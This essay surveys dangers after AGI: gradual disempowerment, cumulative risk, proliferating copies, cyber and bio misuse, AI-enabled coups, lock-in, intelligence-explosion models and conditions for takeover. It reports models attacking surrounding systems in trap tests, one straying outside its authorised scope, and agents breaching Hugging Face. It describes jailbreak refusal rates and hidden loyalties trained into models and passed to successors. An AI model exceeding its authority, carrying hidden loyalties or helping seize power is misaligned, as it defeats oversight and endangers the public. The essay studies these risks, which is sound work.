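Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as saying that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". A slow decline would fail that test by definition, even if it ended in extinction. A more useful test is whether people could recover. Governments have seized property, abolished rights and committed genocide, but Kulveit and colleagues note that they always relied on people and tended to collapse if they couldn't meet basic human needs. Those who consider gradual decline an existential risk claim that AI could end this reliance on people everywhere.

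By the same test, a very unequal society whose citizens could still vote out their rulers would be a political failure, even if it lasted for decades. Rule by a few people with an automated army is harder to classify. Humanity as a whole would not be disempowered, because those rulers would have control, but everyone else might have no way to remove them. This could result from a deliberate seizure of power or, without any plot, from the market and political pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

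Letting AI make decisions isn't always harmful, either. The critic thinks well-aligned AI could be wiser and less selfish than people, and that refusing to hand it control might be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues would consider it an enormous loss if humanity could no longer direct resources, even if living standards never fell. Some of this disagreement is about values, but it matters less while people can change their minds, as a patient who follows a surgeon's advice can still choose another surgeon. Delegating to AI becomes much more dangerous when nobody can reverse it.

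### What evidence would support the thesis?

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also measure how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much it spends without supervision, and how much popular culture it produces. Wages alone could be misleading, because in the researchers' simplified model of automation, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. Several years of rising pay would therefore not refute the thesis.

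A falling labour share would support only the first half of the argument, that institutions need people less. The second half is that institutions then serve people less well. Researchers could test this by comparing countries where the share of public revenue that comes from wages falls at different rates. The thesis would gain support if civil liberties, public services and governments' responsiveness to voters declined most where that share fell fastest, and other causes could not explain the pattern. It would lose support if governments went on responding to voters regardless of where their revenue came from.

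The claim about competition is also testable. Christiano and Kulveit both expect countries that restrict AI to fall behind. It would count against them if such countries kept up for many years, or if governments withdrew AI from important work when citizens objected, even when that meant considerable losses. If popular reforms repeatedly failed because AI companies threatened to leave, that would support the claim.

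The most informative test would be whether, once most human work has lost its economic value, ordinary people could still win political changes that powerful companies oppose. Nobody can run that test until then, and by that point a bad result may be very hard to reverse.

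## Which dangers remain or grow after AGI exists?

Developers who build one AGI safely still face the problem Carlsmith raised, that a more powerful system may follow. Rivals will build their own models, and companies and governments will run more copies and give them more authority. Each of these changes adds ways for something to go wrong, even if the first AGI never misbehaves.

Recent OpenAI models show that safety in one version may not carry over to the next. OpenAI set traps in the hardest ExploitGym tasks to check for a repeat of the Hugging Face attack. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1, because it strayed outside its authorised scope.

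Outside testers then found a different problem in GPT-6.2. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused to help users evade screening, the checks meant to keep dangerous biological material from the wrong buyers. SecureBio tested this version with its outer filters off, and GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests under the same condition. The filters would still have blocked the requests, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version before the release on 17 November. The testing caught the problem, but developers have to repeat it for every version.

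### How a continuing risk adds up

If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, a figure used here only for illustration, the chance of at least one in *n* years would be 1 − 0.99^*n*, or about 10% in ten years and 39% in fifty. A one-time 10% risk on the day AGI arrives would be about as large as the first ten years of this continuing risk, but only a quarter as large as fifty years of it.

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year and that the years are independent. Learning would lower the risk over time, while growing capability could raise it.

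| Yearly risk | Chance of catastrophe in 10 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 10% | 39% |
| Starts at 1% and shrinks by a twentieth each year | 8% | 17% |
| Starts at 1% and grows by a twentieth each year | 12% | 88% |

The three cases hardly differ in the first decade but differ enormously later, so ten calm years would be poor evidence of whether the risk was rising or falling. If the risk kept shrinking at this rate, the total risk would never exceed about 18%.

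The years may not be independent either. Perhaps the yearly risk is either 2% or zero, with equal probability, depending on some fact about AI that nobody yet knows. The risk in the first year is still 1%, but the fifty-year total is 32% instead of 39%, and each year that passes safely makes it more likely that the risk is zero.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very rapid technological progress to raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years, because it would produce new weapons and upset the balance of power between countries. But they note that societies tend to spend more on safety as they grow richer. A society that became rich from AI before the worst weapons appeared might be more careful with them.

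### More copies and more developers

After training an AI system, a developer can run as many copies of it as its computers allow. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that, if the trends of early 2025 continued, the number of copies at a given level of ability could grow about 25-fold a year. More computing hardware accounted for a factor of 2.5 and greater efficiency for a factor of 10. At that rate, 100,000 copies would become 2.5 million after one year and more than 60 million after two.

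Rare failures become common when many copies of an AI run at once. If each copy does something seriously harmful once in every million days of work, on average, 100,000 copies will produce one such event every ten days, and 60 million copies will produce 60 a day. Most of these events might be easy to contain, but people would have to keep containing them.

Other developers would also catch up. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability was falling about threefold a year. A $1 billion training run would cost about $12 million four years later from this change alone. A leading developer can use its head start to prepare defences, but it can't expect to remain the only one with AGI. Some later developers will be less careful. Anyone who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, also lets users try to remove its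 safeguards.

### Misuse in hacking and biology

The spread of AGI is most dangerous where a single user could do great harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, has two main capability levels, High and Critical. A model is rated High in hacking if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

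A model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. GPT-6 Astra became its first Critical model, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI initially limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

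OpenAI based the rating partly on attacks that experts had asked Astra to attempt. Astra built an attack that escaped a well-protected browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. These results show what Astra can do with tools and access that most users don't have.

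Much therefore depends on whether the restrictions hold. OpenAI reported that in tests that used tricks to get forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. A developer can't rely on refusals alone, because an attacker can keep trying. If ten attempts were independent, an attacker facing a 91.5% refusal rate would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance should be lower, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also filters conversations and restricts suspicious accounts.

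The same ability helps defenders. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla began to fix. They also used it to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI disclosed 304 critical Linux findings to the system's maintainers and proposed fixes.

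If defenders get such a model a few months before attackers do, they can fix many vulnerabilities before they are exploited. But a patch protects only those who install it, and it may also show attackers what to look for in unpatched systems. A hospital with old software could be less safe for a while, even as the best-run systems become much safer.

Defence is slower in biology than in software, because a software fix can reach millions of computers within days, while people have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. OpenAI rates a model's biological and chemical risk as High if the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon. The rating would be Critical if the model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making a biological weapon without people.

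OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind-6, a biological research model released on 30 October, a High capability rating. The model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but differs in which questions it will answer and who may use it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, it refused 9.4% of questions, while Astra refused 29.2%. To estimate what safety training might be hiding, OpenAI also counted every refusal as a correct answer. The resulting score was 85%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. Besides knowledge, making a weapon requires materials and laboratory skill.

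OpenAI gives access to Rosalind only to approved organisations with a legitimate purpose. Customers must have a qualified person review the model's output before they use that output in experiments. These rules protect the public only while OpenAI controls the weights, because anyone who stole the weights could ignore the rules.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic likewise judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold of highest concern, CB-2, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. But it said that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if used without safeguards. Thresholds at both companies are partly matters of judgement, and each company judges its own products.

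The danger doesn't necessarily rise with every release. SecureBio found mixed changes in GPT-6.2's biological abilities and no distinct jump over earlier models. People can also use the time between releases to build defences that work regardless of which AI an attacker has. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest germ-killing ultraviolet lights indoors, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems to track new pathogens. Existing law also helps, because hacking and biological weapons are already illegal. Governments can require DNA suppliers to check their customers, which can stop an attacker who doesn't fear prison but is less useful against a government with its own laboratories.

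### Could a small group use AI to seize power?

Restricting dangerous models reduces misuse by outsiders but leaves the strongest systems with a few people. The 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what such people could do. Plotters, like governments, have always relied on people, any of whom might expose the plan or refuse to help. AI that can do the helpers' work would remove this obstacle.

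A plot is much harder to keep secret when more people are involved. If each helper independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, a plot with 20 helpers has an 82% chance of staying secret, while one with 1,000 helpers has about a 0.004% chance (0.99^1000).

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. The most obvious is for a leader to fill the army and government with AI systems personally loyal to that leader. Each replacement might look like an ordinary efficiency gain, and the change becomes visible only when the leader gives an unlawful order that human officers would have refused. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI should do if its developers told it to obey both the United States Constitution and the president, and the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. Developers and governments need to answer that question before they give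 the system weapons.

Someone inside an AI company might also train a model with a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to serve every user but will secretly help one person at a decisive moment. If that model later helps build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, perhaps to systems that the armed forces buy years afterwards. Such a model would be as hard to detect as a scheming one. But the plot would need a human insider, whom investigators might catch by ordinary means, such as checking records of who changed the training data.

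The third danger is exclusive access. A company's leaders or a few officials might have AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. They could use it to plan a coup and overcome defences.

Exclusive access depends most on a fast takeoff, because rivals have time to catch up during a slow one. A leader could build a personally loyal army over many years, even if AI progress is gradual. A slow takeoff gives auditors more time to find hidden loyalties, but also gives those loyalties more time to spread.

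AI aligned only with its operator's wishes would not prevent a coup, since it could serve a plotter as an obedient army. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, the plotters would also have made an AI takeover easier by giving it weapons and authority with few other people to check on it.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and auditors to check it for hidden loyalties. They also want several independent groups to share access to the most powerful capabilities and oversee their use.

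Rival powers already provide some protection. Competing companies might expose a plot, and opponents with comparable AI could resist it. Foreign governments are less reliable, since they may be unwilling to intervene in a country with nuclear weapons or may prefer the new ruler. Coups are illegal, but judges depend on other people to enforce their rulings. The law therefore protects people best if lawmakers act early, for example by requiring that military AI refuse unlawful orders and that no single official be able to change its instructions.

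These protections conflict with the restrictions that prevent misuse. By limiting GPT-6 Cyber to a few customers, OpenAI keeps a dangerous tool from criminals, but it also gives itself and those customers an ability that others lack. If it published the model, nobody would have exclusive access, but any criminal could use it too. Oversight by several independent bodies is a better compromise, provided they can see how the developer itself uses its models.

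### Why AI could make a regime permanent

People have usually been able to undo a seizure of power eventually, but Finnveden and two colleagues argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that this might change. They claim that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for at least millions of years. Their argument requires AI that can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person, but not superintelligence. They allow that the necessary methods might take more time to develop after AGI arrives.

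They first explain why past governments did not last. Hitler's planned thousand-year Reich ended after 12 years because it lost a war. Other regimes changed because their leaders died, their supporters turned on them, or new technology favoured different values, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. It is uncertain how much leaders' deaths matter. One analysis they cite suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power for only four more years.

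An institution run by AI could avoid many of these changes. Written laws and scriptures survive for centuries, but readers have to guess what the people who wrote them would have thought of a new situation. The institution could instead ask a stored AI mind, keeping many copies of it in different places and using the answer that most of them gave.

Such an institution can greatly reduce errors by having several copies vote. If random damage gives each copy a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that most of three copies are wrong is about 0.03%. With five copies, it is about 0.001%. Voting works less well if all the copies change their minds for the same reason, such as a persuasive new argument. The institution could then consult a fresh copy of the original that had not heard the argument, or forbid discussion of the subject.

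Finnveden and his colleagues are confident that AI could preserve information for very long periods. They are less certain about preserving motives, because they cannot identify and rule out every way an AI's values might drift. They also assume the institution has overwhelming military and economic power, which a regime with strong rivals would lack. The institution could use that power to watch for opponents and stop them from building dangerous weapons.

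The paper is mostly about what would be possible and much less about what is likely. Holden Karnofsky has used lock-in to argue that this century could be the most important in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he named it as a weak point of his case and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". A claim about millions of years is hard to test, but a regime that lasted a few centuries would need far less perfect technology and would still be bad enough for the people living under it.

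Lock-in can happen gradually. As *AGI and Lock-in* points out, a government could first make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to make itself secure for centuries. Even a 0.1% yearly chance of entering a permanent state would add up to about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

Rival powers could prevent any one regime from controlling the world, but each might still become permanent within its own borders. They might also use AI to enforce a treaty that none of them could later leave. Such a treaty would be welcome if it banned a weapon able to destroy civilisation, but much less so if it divided the world between dictators. Finnveden and his colleagues think some stability could be good, particularly if it protected basic rights while leaving people free to change other things by voting. Lawmakers can already keep arrangements reversible by making emergency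 powers and new AI systems expire unless an elected body renews them.

### Can people leave these problems to aligned AI?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against relying on aligned superintelligence to solve every other problem, because some problems arise too early for it to help. For example, someone could use less capable, perfectly obedient AI to seize power before superintelligence exists. The superintelligence would then serve that person, and nobody else could ask it to restore the old government.

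Some opportunities also disappear. Before anyone knows who will lead in AI, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed share of power afterwards to a gamble on all or none of it, but once one of them has won, it has little reason to share. Treaties and new institutions can also take years to negotiate, however good the advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait, including most preparation for advanced nanotechnology, which they expect to come late.

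They argue mainly from the prospect of very rapid progress, but accept that society will face many such challenges without it. Most of these dangers already exist in weaker forms. Biologists are getting better at engineering organisms, armies are buying more autonomous weapons, and a few companies control the leading AI models. Governments can already use AI to watch their citizens. None of these dangers requires AI to improve itself, although better AI would make each one worse.

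Speed mostly affects how well people can respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the events of the twentieth century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier.

But a slow transition exposes people to danger for longer. A risk of 3% a year for five years gives a total risk of about 14%, while 1% a year for fifty years gives 39%. Extra time makes people safer only if they use it to lower the yearly risk.

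## Could an intelligence explosion still come after AGI?

A transition that has been slow so far could still become fast. Altman expected a long gap between AGI and superintelligence, but its length depends partly on whether people or AI do the research. While people do most of it, progress can't go much faster than they can work. If AI takes over, the feedback that I. J. Good described could make each improvement come sooner than the last. As far as outsiders can tell, people still led most AI research in late 2026, so the lack of an explosion by then doesn't show whether automated research would cause one.

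Automation alone might not lead to an intelligence explosion, because good ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, disagreeing with I. J. Good, who thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They ask whether AI could produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up even if nobody adds human researchers or computing power.

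### Does each doubling come sooner than the last?

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) works through a simple case in which AI does all the research on AI software and the hardware never changes. Software here includes training methods, data and model design. The case starts with one AGI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, AI is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AGIs.

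If doubling efficiency again takes six papers, the two AGIs need three months. If a third doubling takes 18 papers, four AGIs need four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing because the work grows faster than the number of AGIs. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AGIs finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed grows by half again, four AGIs finish the third doubling in about five weeks. Each doubling then takes a quarter less time than the one before, and if that pattern continued, efficiency would become unlimited after eight months. Physical limits would eventually end the process, but nobody knows how far above the first AGI they lie.

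In the general version of the model, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. Twice as many AI researchers share the work, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

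The table shows how long ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, would take if the first took a month.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 85 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 2 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3 months |

At *r* = 0.8 the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, but software still improves a thousandfold in about two years. People could therefore face very rapid change without an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

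The one-month starting point is an example. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months when they wrote, and guess that a large AI workforce could shorten this to a month or two. A developer with enough computers to train a leading model can then use them to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But the first systems that can do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do only as much as a few thousand experts until their efficiency improved.

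### What the model leaves out

Researchers can estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the number of people working on it grew. Eth and Davidson collect such estimates from the research group Epoch AI. The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, the central estimates run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

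Eth and Davidson estimated *r* at about 1 to 4 from this evidence, then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 to allow for fixed hardware. Past researchers had ever larger computers, which let them discover methods that work only at large scale, and those easy discoveries would run out if the hardware stopped growing. The lower range covers every row of the table, so we can't tell from the historical evidence whether a thousandfold improvement would take 85 years or three months.

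The model also leaves out experiments, although researchers have to test their ideas on computers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that a model without experiments may overstate the case for an explosion. Suppose a project takes five days of thinking and five days of running experiments. AI that thinks a hundred times faster would finish the project only about twice as fast, because the experiments would still take five days. If the AI also chose its experiments so well that it needed a tenth as many, the project would take just over half a day.

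*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, is mainly about whether better thinking can replace experiments in this way. They tried to measure this from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. Both later joined Cunningham's team, which calls their findings inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing on final training runs and the rest on experiments. Experiments are clearly important to AI research today, but nobody knows how many of them a better researcher could do without.

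Training takes time too, often months for a leading model. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion more than prevent it, since a developer can use some of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next training run. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful model.

AI may also help with only part of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve just one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's cost to zero, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve holds it back.

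Assuming that hardware stays fixed may understate the chance of an explosion. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which developers can spend on chips. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. This second feedback loop is slower than the software one because factories and power stations take longer to build, but it could keep progress accelerating after the easy software improvements run out.

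### How strong was the feedback in 2026?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that a self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents and is rising. Over a year in which the index gained 15 points, research would become about 3.6 times as productive at 9% a point, compared with about eight times at 15%.

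The gap between 9% and 15% is too uncertain to be very reassuring. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the co-authors described their calibration as "very loose" and meant as a first draft. They listed several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration stop early, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Anthropic has published a more direct measure, the share of its AI research that Claude leads. This share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to the company's September post on the pace of AI development. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure needs an outside check. The company also reported no sustained twofold acceleration.

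Those two results are compatible. If AI does 26% of the work and people spend all the time saved on the rest, research goes only about 1.35 times as fast. It goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast at 90% and twenty times as fast at 95%. On this simple calculation, most of the speed-up comes when automation is nearly complete, provided nothing else becomes a bottleneck. A modest effect at 26% is therefore weak evidence about what would happen at 95%.

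Broader measures show no clear break in 2026 either. In Epoch AI's data to September, the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. But developers were adding chips and staff throughout, so the steady trend doesn't show how quickly AI would improve without those additions. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete has become less useful because its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, a level one model had reached by the spring. Naam sees no acceleration in OpenAI's results on real research tasks, which is evidence against a strong effect at that company.

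An acceleration might also begin before anyone could see it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology. When this number is above 1, improvements in AI amplify one another from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, they die away. The number can pass 1 at any level of capability, and AI can improve quickly while the number stays below 1.

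Suppose AI already does all the research, software efficiency doubles in six months, and *r* is 1.2. The next three doublings would take about 5.3, 4.8 and 4.2 months. Epoch AI estimated that the software efficiency of language models doubled every eight months up to 2023, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. With measurements that imprecise, analysts could easily miss such an acceleration for more than a year.

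Better data exist inside the companies. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues call AI's contribution to AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. They suggest that governments revise plans that assume slow progress if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, and they warn that annual assessments would be too slow. In the table above, an *r* of 1.2 produces a thousandfold gain in six months, which could happen entirely between two annual reports.

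Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI that does research. No company has much reason to publish such figures if its competitors don't.

### What do forecasters expect?

Dario Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". His company, Anthropic, had been more guarded in June. *When AI builds itself* used the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and said that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Some people use the term for any help that AI gives to AI research. Amodei's claim is hard to dispute in that sense, but it doesn't show that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

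A September paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame. That would bring AI much closer to doing all the research, which is what the feedback model assumes, but *r* would still be unknown. Eth and Davidson think that once AI does all the research, a software explosion is "at least decently likely", even on fixed hardware, if people do nothing to prevent it.

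Sceptics mostly accept that AI will do more of the research but doubt that progress will keep accelerating. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that as developers apply more computing power and more agents to a problem, more of the work will be repetitive or wasted. It expects progress to look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve in hindsight, but still expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years.

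*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* objects to the idea that a company could avoid most obstacles by using its best models internally. Companies want customers across the economy to adopt their systems, so they have to deal with slow institutions, and the author regards such bottlenecks as a permanent part of AI development. This objection is stronger against a self-improvement loop that depends on revenue than against one that runs on computers a company already owns.

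More argument is unlikely to settle whether an intelligence explosion would follow AGI. Sarma and colleagues observe that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. The post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for tests instead. For example, a company could give similar teams of AI researchers different amounts of computing power and measure how far the teams with less fell behind. If those teams kept up, the most common reason for expecting an explosion to stall, a lack of computing power, would look much weaker.

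### Could a different kind of AI take off?

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects a sharp takeoff that needs no feedback from AI research. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that large language models will never become superintelligent, but that some other kind of AI eventually will. He cites the human brain as evidence that a better method exists. People invented farming, science and rockets with one basic brain design, though evolution never prepared it for those tasks.

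Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text. This makes them useful quickly, but it is unclear how they could go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to build up its understanding from scratch, as AlphaZero did with chess. Researchers would do most of their work before the system could do anything impressive. After that, he thinks, a little more research would take it past human level, just as AlphaZero needed little extra work to go from skilled to superhuman play.

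He guesses that getting from a seemingly irrelevant AI system to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and no more than two years. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in that time. He says the *AI 2027* scenario involves millions of person-years for the same step. He also guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system.

Bostrom described the speed of AI improvement as the effort put into it divided by its difficulty. In the usual story of an intelligence explosion, the difficulty rises steeply but the effort rises faster. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low once researchers find the right approach, so ordinary human effort would be enough for rapid improvement.

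If he is right, years of gradual progress with language models would teach people little about the system that matters. Its developers might never release an early version, so nobody could learn from iterative deployment. Regulators who watched only large data centres could miss the system, because tens of thousands of groups would have enough computing power to train it. Researchers would have to solve alignment while the approach still looked unpromising.

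One objection is that someone would already have found such a profitable method. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare, but points out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases and that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The second example may now count against him. If the proof that Alpöge and Claude announced in November is sound, a language model has helped discover something no person knew, at least in one field, and that is harder to explain if such models mostly imitate.

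Another objection is that developers could compensate for the new system's weaknesses with speed, size and extra copies before it reached human level, so its progress would look smooth. Byrnes replies that this would require an obstacle that allowed the system to do impressive work but kept it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research, and he can't think of one. But language models did impressive work for years without becoming superintelligent, and few people could have listed all the obstacles in advance.

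The brain shows that a very efficient general learner is possible, but not that engineers would go from a weak version to a superhuman one within two years. Byrnes's figures are guesses based on his own theory of how the brain works, and he has little confidence in his estimate that such AI is 5 to 25 years away. His argument is still a reason not to treat smooth progress in one kind of AI as proof that every kind will progress smoothly.

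### From superintelligence to catastrophe

Even a sudden superintelligence would not immediately have the power to defeat humanity. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) lists six conditions for a fast catastrophe, where "fast" means between a few minutes and a couple of weeks. The table combines the two conditions that concern knowledge.

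| Condition | What could prevent it |
|---|---|
| A superintelligent agent exists | Progress in AI research fizzles out |
| It already knows what it needs, or can quickly find out | The necessary experiments take months |
| It quickly turns this knowledge into control | People restrict its permissions and must approve important actions |
| Its knowledge and control are enough to cause a catastrophe | People limit the damage that any one system can do |
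| It soon uses them to do so | Developers have aligned it |

A fast catastrophe requires all of these conditions, so it won't happen if any one of them fails. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, thinks the condition about knowledge is the weakest when an AI needs new physical technology. Greater intelligence helps the AI choose which experiment to run, but cells still take time to grow.

He tested this with a simulation in which agents search for useful discoveries. On each attempt, an agent picks either the best available idea or one at random, and more intelligent agents pick the best one more often. Suppose one idea in ten is useful. An agent that picks the best idea 90% of the time succeeds on 91% of its attempts, while one that does so 10% of the time succeeds on 19%, so the first is about 4.8 times as fast. As useful ideas become rarer, this ratio approaches nine but never exceeds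 it. When each test took 100 times as long, even a perfect agent needed about 95 times as long to finish. In a digital task, adding steps that required authorisation cut the more intelligent agent's speed advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

The limit of nine follows from how Luuk set up the simulation. His agents can't invent quicker tests, run many at once or replace an experiment with a calculation, all of which a superintelligence might do. The limit is also higher when the agent starts out much worse at choosing, reaching 1,000 in his most extreme comparison. The simulation illustrates why waiting for results can hold back a very intelligent agent, but it can't measure by how much.

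Luuk recognises two ways an AI could avoid slow experiments. A dangerous system might already exist, with only a weak permission check to stop an AI from using it, or the AI might do everything it needs on computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from superintelligent, but they gained access to real systems within days without any physical experiment. He therefore recommends limiting what AI agents can do and which secrets they can reach, and adding physical steps to important digital processes.

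His argument is a reason to think a takeover within two weeks of the first superintelligence is less likely if the AI would first have to invent new physical technology. The argument is much weaker over a year or two, because the AI would have time to run the necessary experiments and people might give it laboratories.
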